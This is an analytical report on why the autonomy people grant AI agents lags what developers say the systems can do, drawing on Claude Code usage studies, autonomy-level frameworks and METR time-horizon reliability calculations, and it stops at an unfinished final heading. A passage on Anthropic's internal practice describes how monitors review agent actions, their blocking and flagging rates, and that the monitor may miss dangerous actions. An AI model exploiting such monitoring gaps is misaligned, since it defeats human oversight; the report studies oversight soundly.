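# Why deployed AI autonomy lags what developers believe systems can safely do

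## What is said to lag behind what

AI agents are language models connected to tools that let them run programs, change files, browse websites and send messages. Whoever deploys an agent decides how much it may do before a person has to check its work. The companies that build these systems say that people let them do less, or get less out of them, than the models could manage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, concludes that "existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice", and calls the difference a deployment overhang. Fidji Simo, head of products at ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience day to day. Microsoft's chief executive had already made a similar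 case, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent could read the code, write the change, run the tests and correct its own mistakes while the programmer is away. Instead, it stops before each command and waits for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way unless the user changed a setting.

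The agent's capability is what it can do under test conditions. Its granted autonomy is how far it may act without human direction or approval once deployed. The developer is the company that builds and releases the system. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and decides how much it may do unsupervised. The operator here is the programmer, but elsewhere it might be a bank's IT department.

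Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". By that standard, a system that waits for a click before every step hardly counts as an agent, which makes the lag difficult to state. Anthropic's usage study defines an agent only as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This looser definition is more useful here because it leaves open how closely anyone supervises the system.

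Capability is often expressed as a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (since superseded). This is how long the work would take a person, not how long the model ran. At a 50% success rate, an operator can expect about half the attempts at such tasks to fail.

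### Autonomy belongs to a deployment

Some researchers use "autonomy" for what a model can do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as the most complex task an agent can finish from end to end above a chosen success rate. On that definition, the coding agent has the same autonomy whether or not it has to stop for approval, so we need a second quantity to describe the gap between what it could do alone and what its operator lets it do alone.

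In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user. Their example varies only that role, keeping the same model, tools, computer and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

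| Level | Role of the user | What happens to the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user which areas deserve more reading. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. |
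| 4 | Approver | The agent goes ahead alone, stopping when it needs a password or a sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The model is no more capable in the last row than in the first, so we can't say how autonomous it is until someone specifies the deployment. Even a fairly weak agent can run without supervision if its job is simple and narrow enough.

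In the table, "operator" means a user who directs everything personally. Elsewhere in this report, the term is broader, and an operator may take any of the five roles.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision for the developer. If developers alone decided it, the lag would be their own doing. Anthropic's usage study seems closer to how deployed agents behave. It describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", because models sometimes stop to ask a question when they could have carried on, and users differ in how closely they watch.

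*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that most cover a range. ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs from level 2 to level 4. The split is sharper on business platforms, where the software works at level 1 or 2 while staff are designing an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change with nobody watching. A survey of a firm using such a platform would find little autonomy during the design phase but might find much more a month later.

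### Three beliefs behind one claim

A developer who is said to believe that a system can safely do more may believe only that the model can do the task. In January 2026, OpenAI argued that people underuse its products, citing GDPval, its own test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The best models of the time matched industry experts in about 70% of cases. This is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show what happened in the remaining 30%, which matters to an operator because a deleted database is much worse than a dull slide deck.

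A developer may also mean that its staff looked for serious failures and found none. Outsiders can seldom check this. Staufer and colleagues found that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and they found no information about third-party testing for 23. They used public documents up to the end of 2025, so some firms may have run tests without disclosing them. Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine of the agents, so prospective operators can find out how well an agent performs somewhat more often than whether anyone tested it for safety.

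Developers are noticeably more careful about the most demanding belief, that operators should actually run the system unsupervised. By November 2026 Claude Code started most interactive sessions in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Yet Anthropic warns in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells users not to treat it as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. Users can also switch off the permission checks altogether, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against this outside isolated environments. This advice is consistent with the deployment overhang, which is a claim about what models can handle. But a programmer who insists on reading every sensitive command is doing what the developer recommends, so it would be odd to count that programmer as lagging behind the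 developer's beliefs.

Operators may also authorise less autonomy than they could technically support. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, requires demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and company policy, and an accountable person's decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one of these conditions does not mean the others are met.

### Latitude and depth of use

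OpenAI's term "capability overhang" sounds like Anthropic's but refers to something else. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), published a few days earlier, instead compares capability with the value that people, businesses and countries capture. Value differs from use, since one well-chosen question can be worth more than a week of heavy use.

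Deployment overhang is a gap in how much autonomy people give a system, while capability overhang is a gap in how deeply they use it. A lawyer who puts a model through hours of hard reasoning but reads every line before acting on it uses the model deeply and grants it almost no autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse case, an agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision.

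OpenAI measured depth by counting reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a power user (at the 95th percentile) used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost 3 times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the median subscriber, and more than 5 times as many per message. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026) presented the sevenfold figure and a threefold difference between countries as a reason for governments to work with OpenAI on adoption.

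OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the comparison is "an imperfect proxy" because it does not measure the most the tools can do. This is a major limitation, since the figures only compare users with other users. Heavy users of almost any product use it several times as much as the median customer, and if every subscriber became seven times more active, the ratio would still be seven. The employees build and study the product for a living, so their habits are a poor guide to what a dentist or a shopkeeper is missing.

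Heavier use is also not the same as better use. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI's figures do not establish a link between use and productivity, let alone a causal one, and that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary of more use. OpenAI had pointed out that 19% of active users on its business plan had never tried data analysis, but heise online replied that some of them may have no data to analyse. The analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that talk of a gap looked to him like a way to avoid saying that the product does not clearly fit its market.

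Events in 2026 gave the objection some support. Several technology companies had encouraged staff to consume as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. By July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026) was reporting that costs had climbed without a similar rise in productivity. The Next Web reported that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use after employees gamed it by running agents excessively. But there is also evidence that deeper use has some value. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. In TechRadar's *How to embrace the spirit of ‘Tokenmaxxing’ without breaking the bank*, the head of research at the software firm Jellyfish reports that higher token use was associated with more output in data on 12,000 developers,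 though at a much higher price per unit. These findings don't establish whether the median subscriber would gain by using more.

People who accept the overhang do not always think users should supervise AI less. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, complained that employees give AI tasks that are too small or too big, and giving it too big a task is overuse. Mollick wrote in *The Overhang* (September 2026) that people barely use what current models can do, and that the newest ones reliably complete weeks' worth of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". In his demonstrations he left the production decisions to the model, but he chose the projects, knew the material well enough to spot mistakes, and sent work back. Much of the gap he describes is a lack of good direction, which operators could not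 fix by supervising less.

### Safety signal or friction

When an operator holds an agent back, that decision is evidence about the agent's safety if the operator is more likely to make it when the agent is unsafe for the task than when it is safe. In that case the decision is a safety signal. If it limits autonomy equally whether or not the agent is safe, it is friction.

A restriction is evidence that a system is unsafe only if operators restrict unsafe systems at a higher rate than safe ones. For example, if one in ten systems is unsafe for its task, and operators restrict 60% of the unsafe systems and 20% of the safe ones, the chance that a restricted system is unsafe is 25%, up from 10% for systems overall. If they restrict 60% of both, the chance stays at 10%, however many restrictions one counts.

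ExxonMobil's limits on its AI agents plausibly reflect safety concerns. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system there that helps engineers work through some 20,000 field reports a year. They judge it capable of carrying out tasks with tools under supervision, but the company only lets it advise. They explain that nobody can check its outputs against an independent record of the correct answers, and that engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. On the company's data platform, where staff can verify results and reverse most actions, a second agent may act under supervision. The restriction is tighter where errors are harder to catch or repair, and the authors expect to relax it for particular sub-tasks as checking improves. They give no accident figures, so the case is evidence of how the company reasons,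 but not of whether its reasoning is correct.

In the example of the programmer at lunch, the cause is friction if the agent asks before each command only because the programmer never opened the settings. The same prompts would appear whether the agent was dependable or reckless, so friction cannot help an outsider tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Anthropic called its original ask-first default "purposefully conservative", so the setting may well reflect a safety judgement by the developer, but the programmer made no such judgement by leaving it alone. Friction can still protect people, since a prompt the programmer never chose may stop a bad command. It can also be sensible, as when a firm declines to pay for an agent it does not need.

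For each cause of the lag, the question is whether operators would hold back just as much if the system were safe. The answer will not always be a clear yes or no, even for a single decision. Zheng and colleagues keep the data-platform agent under supervision partly because an unchecked repair job could corrupt other data, which sounds like a signal. But they add that the company is not prepared to delegate more on so critical a platform "regardless of the agent's technical capabilities". If the company would still refuse however safe the agent became, that part of its caution is friction.

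## How the gap is measured

The most direct way to measure the lag would be to give one agent the same tasks twice, once with its usual pauses and approvals and once without, and compare the results. Most published evidence is less direct and consists of usage logs, surveys of people who build agents, and developers' estimates of how much of their own work they hand over. These sources show fairly well how much autonomy agents are given. Comparing that with capability is harder, because other people measured capability on different tasks and in different units.

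### Claude Code sessions

The deployment-overhang claim rests on Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, which uses records from Claude Code and the company's public API. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from the first request to the last. From the API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude, it drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Each is a single request by the model to use a tool, for instance to open a file or send a message. The API serves thousands of customers doing many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so it can't tell how long any of these agents ran. All the findings about duration therefore come from Claude Code, and almost entirely from programming.

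Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in each turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Only the very longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

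Experienced users also supervised differently. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which Claude doesn't ask permission for each step, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every step in advance have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

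Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval as a steady build-up of trust, but some of it may be users changing a default. The data also has a selection problem, because people who reach 750 sessions are not typical of those who start. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the beginning.

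Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude identify common reasons for both kinds of stop in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
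| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
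| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 23% of its stops, Claude was waiting for someone to give it access or approval. The largest group of stops, in which Claude offers a choice between two approaches, is harder to interpret. A more autonomous agent might have picked one, but whether it should have depends on how much the user cared about the difference.

Users most often interrupted Claude because it lacked information or had made a mistake. Only 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. Of the reasons in the table, this is the closest to plain reluctance to let Claude continue. The table understates that reluctance, though, because people who approve every action beforehand seldom need to interrupt.

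### Tool calls across the API

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these judgements from the text surrounding each call. Anthropic checked a selection by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement that wasn't there. So the true share of calls with a person visibly involved is probably below 73%. But some agents that seemed to run alone may have had a reviewer in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic couldn't see.

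In a sample of this size, the 0.8% judged irreversible amounts to about 8,000 actions. Claude judged the calls one at a time, so it would have missed a series of reversible steps that together had a permanent effect.

People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users. Neither explanation has much to do with danger, so the closer supervision of simple tasks is poor evidence that agents do them unsafely.

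The stakes of a task seem to affect how much autonomy agents get more than its difficulty does. Claude scored calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm that would follow if something went wrong. Agents monitoring the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4, and agents moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. In these examples, operators gave agents less autonomy where a mistake would do more harm. This is sensible, but they might also restrict an agent that hardly ever made mistakes. High risk and high autonomy seldom occurred together, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups of calls were security tests.

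Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. About half the calls still came from outside software engineering, so The Decoder's headline on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, goes too far. Anthropic also sampled calls rather than customers, so a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times counts far more than an agent that sends one reminder a day. But the concentration limits how far the Claude Code findings extend. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer takes more effort.

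### Do the figures show an overhang?

Anthropic's main argument for an overhang is that the length of the longest turns rose smoothly. If it depended only on what models can do, it should have jumped whenever a new model came out, so something besides capability was probably changing. And if people were letting the same model run for longer in December than in October, it could presumably have run that long in October too.

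The smooth curve is evidence against capability as the only cause, although gradual adoption of each new model could also have smoothed out the jumps. But the curve doesn't show that people had been withholding autonomy. Anthropic lists more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code among the possible causes. A programmer who starts handing over bigger jobs will see longer turns even while supervising just as closely. And if Claude Code got better at managing long tasks, the longer turns came from a more capable system rather than from an existing ability that had gone unused.

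For the argument to hold, the long turns must also have gone well, and turn length doesn't measure that. An agent that spends half an hour stuck counts as having worked for half an hour.

Anthropic has some evidence about results from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is better evidence that people can intervene less without harming the work, although Claude rated both difficulty and success. But it is weaker evidence of an overhang than Anthropic suggests, because if autonomy were keeping pace with capability, we would also expect staff to intervene less as the agent improved. To find a lag, we would need to know how many of the remaining 3.3 interventions were unnecessary.

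From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and new users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users don't change their habits. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. If new users double the number of turns and none of theirs is that long, only one turn in two thousand now lasts more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls.

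Claude Code was also growing quickly in the autumn, so beginners were probably pulling the figure down then too, and the rise among committed users may have been steeper than the published curve. But Anthropic also suggests that people worked on hobby projects over the holidays and then returned to more tightly defined work. If so, some of the early-January peak was seasonal.

Anthropic then compares its usage data with METR's five-hour time horizon. The 99.9th percentile turn lasts about 42 minutes, a seventh of that horizon, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the horizon is measured in human working time. If an agent takes 20 minutes to finish a job that would take a person five hours, it has reached the full horizon, but the usage data records a 20-minute turn. Making the agent faster therefore makes it look less autonomous. Anthropic's Fast Mode generates output 2.5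 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would shrink to 18 minutes.

The median turn is no better for this purpose, because most people don't bring the hardest task a model can manage. Someone who asks Claude to rename a variable will get a very short turn even if nobody has restricted what Claude may do. Anthropic says the two metrics are not directly comparable but concludes that together they suggest a lag, and it is hard to see how they can.

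I find the changes in auto-approval more persuasive than the comparison of minutes with hours, and I would even if the units in that comparison matched. But this holds only if the same people loosened their supervision over time.

 If they did, they came to regard some of their earlier caution as unnecessary.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's later study of Claude Code, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made each decision rather than how much time passed. It covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change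 and what code to write.

Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 8 when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude took control of planning.

By this measure, programmers already leave most of the details of the work to agents. They mainly keep the choice of what to build, and it isn't clear that this should count as a lag, because making that choice doesn't hold the agent back the way approving every command does.

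Users who knew more about the task got more work from each instruction. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. Claude rated expertise from the transcript on a five-point scale, based on command of the subject, so an accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can be an expert without knowing how to program. Part of the difference comes from what experts work on. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 40% more, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

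Experts' sessions also went better. Novices reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users at the intermediate level and above reached it in 28% to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

What Claude can do in practice depends partly on who is directing it, which complicates the idea of a single capability that operators fail to use. Novices get less independent work out of Claude and also get worse results, so their shorter chains of actions may reflect what Claude can do under their direction rather than excessive caution. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and presumably where Claude has the most freedom.

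### Limits that builders set in advance

A programmer using Claude Code can decide from minute to minute how much to let it do, but in many businesses the engineers who build an agent decide this in advance. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied these choices for *Measuring Agents in Production* by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The survey included 86 systems that were in production or on trial with users.

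Among these deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered the question, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. Similarly, 16 of the 20 teams interviewed used workflows whose sequence they had fixed in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It handles each stage by itself but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment with strict automated checks.

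The teams said they limited the number of steps because of the complexity of the problems, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, and its response time. They also reported that errors grew as tasks became more complex, which often led them to add human checks. A limit that a team sets after seeing such errors is closer to a safety signal than a default nobody has changed, but one set to keep response times down is friction, since a slow agent annoys customers however safe it is. Pan and colleagues don't divide the 68% by reason, so the figure includes both kinds of limit.

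A limit on steps also doesn't necessarily hold an agent back. If the insurance agent can finish its job in eight steps, a cap of ten doesn't restrict it. The average Claude Code prompt set off about ten actions, so if steps and actions are roughly the same size, a cap of ten would interrupt a good deal of ordinary programming. Research prototypes in the survey ran for more steps than deployed agents, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that teams try out greater autonomy and then reduce it for deployment. But prototypes don't have to satisfy customers, and their extra steps don't show that they worked well.

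The survey is also getting old. The teams that named their models were mostly using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all long superseded. The reasons teams gave will probably stay relevant longer than the percentages. Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events at Berkeley. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

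### What developers do themselves

Developers are probably the most likely to grant AI systems as much autonomy as they believe the systems can handle, because their staff know the models well, can change any setting, and work mostly on software.

The figure that developers publicise most is the share of their code written by AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reported that AI generated 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it. These shares provide very little information about how autonomously the AI worked, because an engineer may still read every line it writes.

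Google DeepMind published figures in October 2026 that help to separate the two. AI wrote most of its production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development "but humans remain involved". It is hard to establish that a change "needed" a human, because records can show that a person took part but not that the change would have failed without them. An overhang would consist of exactly those changes where the person took part but made no difference.

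Anthropic tried to measure delegation more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The paper covers how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The first measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

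By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the results. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's level of involvement, so Claude was grading its own contribution, as it had in the usage studies.

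The February figure complicates the overhang claim, because Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's own research and development in the month when the company announced that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Anthropic's staff may have been holding back, but the company was also arguing at the time that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, which suggests that the model wasn't ready to lead much of this work. The two claims can both be true, since fixing bugs is easier than doing research. The rise to 26% in six months could reflect better models, greater trust or both, and the index can't separate them.

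Even the judgement about Opus 4.6 was partly a matter of opinion. Models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. When tests no longer distinguish one model from the next, a developer's belief about what its system can do may rest on the impressions of a few employees.

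Anthropic's staff can't inspect everything their agents do, and software does most of the checking. IT之家 reports that one monitor examines actions before they run. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000 actions. Other monitors look at completed work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and around 50 of those go to a person. People therefore review far less than they would if they approved each command. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents seldom try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses it when they do.

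Outsiders have had only limited success in checking this picture. METR's evaluators saw internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

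*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes other measures, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a lab's research spending goes on capital. Time records would be useful because they don't depend on a model's assessment of its own work. If Claude leads a quarter of the research, staff should spend noticeably less time on that work.

### What each measure can support

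The measures compare different things, and few include an estimate of what the same system could have done with more freedom.

| Measure | What it compares | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest Claude Code turns (Anthropic) | Running time from month to month, across model releases | Whether the work succeeded, or whether users supervised less or just set bigger tasks |
| Longest turns beside METR's time horizon | Minutes of running time with hours of human work | The size of any gap, because the units differ |
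| Auto-approval and interruptions (Anthropic) | Newer users with more experienced ones | Whether individuals changed or the keenest users stayed |
| API tool calls (Anthropic) | Safeguards, human involvement and risk across kinds of task | What happened over a whole session, or any review outside Anthropic's view |
| Decisions and actions per prompt (Anthropic) | The user's share of the decisions with Claude's | Whether Claude would have made the user's decisions well |
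| Steps before a person intervenes (Pan and colleagues) | Limits on different deployed agents | What those agents could do without the limits |
| Share of code written by AI (The Next Web, The Decoder) | AI-written code with all new code | How closely people directed or checked it |
| Code changes involving a human (Google DeepMind) | Changes with and without human help | Whether the help was necessary |
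| Research and development led by Claude (IT之家) | Levels of automation across Anthropic's work | Whether people kept the rest because Claude couldn't do it or because they preferred to |

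## Test success and the reliability operators need

Anthropic compared its usage data with a 50% time horizon, the length of task Claude completes successfully half the time. Few operators would trust an agent with payroll at that success rate. If a job needs an agent to succeed 95% of the time, the relevant measure is the length of task it completes at that rate, which is much shorter. Some of the apparent lag may therefore come from using 50% as the benchmark.

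### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When it has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate. These professionals start without the background an employee would have. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

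Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape when success is plotted against the logarithm of task length. In a slightly rearranged form, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

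The estimates are least certain for the best models, because the suite contains few tasks those models fail. The version METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026 METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

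METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

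The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

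### From 50% to 80% and 99%

Claude Opus 4.6 has since been superseded, but METR examined its results unusually closely. METR first reported a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and about 63 minutes at 80%. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow, and the 50% figure fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's later tables imply about 70 minutes at 80%.

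These two points determine the curve. Rearranging the formula gives h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) as the task length at which the success rate is p. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Seventy minutes is 0.097 of 719 minutes, so 0.097^β = 0.25, which makes β about 0.595. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 0.0101. Raising that to the power 1/0.595 gives about 0.00044, so the task length for 99% success is about 0.00044 × 719 minutes, or 19 seconds.

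In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its probability of success is then p = 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's half-life, the horizon at which it succeeds half the time. The agent can succeed 80% of the time on tasks up to 0.322h long, and 99% of the time on tasks up to 0.0145h long.

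| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 11 h 59 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| 99% | about 10 min | about 19 seconds |

Both models start from the same horizon at 50%, but at 99% they differ by a factor of more than thirty.

Neither 99% figure deserves much confidence. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. In a suite of 228 tasks, a 1% failure rate is about two tasks. The extrapolation is also fragile. With the figures METR first reported, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of 12.6 minutes and the logistic curve gives 9 seconds. Correcting those figures cut the headline horizon by 17% but doubled the logistic estimate at 99%. A 99% horizon may not even exist. METR tried a curve capped at 99.5%,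 on the grounds that people fail about one trivial task in 100 or 200. If an agent fails 2% of tasks however easy they are, it can't reach 99% success at any task length.

The 80% figure is better supported, though it depends heavily on occasional failures at easy tasks. As an experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better.

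Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found another problem with the original curve's shape. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, how long a task takes is almost unrelated to how hard it is for a model. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

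Even so, Opus 4.6's results are hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate, which predicts an 80% horizon more than three times as long as the fitted one. The risk of failure may be higher near the start of a task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and the median error occurred 18% of the way through. If the risk were constant, the median would be closer to the middle unless nearly all runs failed. But a run can also continue long after it has gone wrong, which makes the error look early. In one case, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for the reply. The sample is also small, and Claude did the annotation.

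Another possibility is that the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks of the same length. Mixing easy and hard tasks produces a shallower curve than any single failure rate would. METR has some direct evidence of such a mixture, which matters a good deal to an operator who wants to run the same job every day.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

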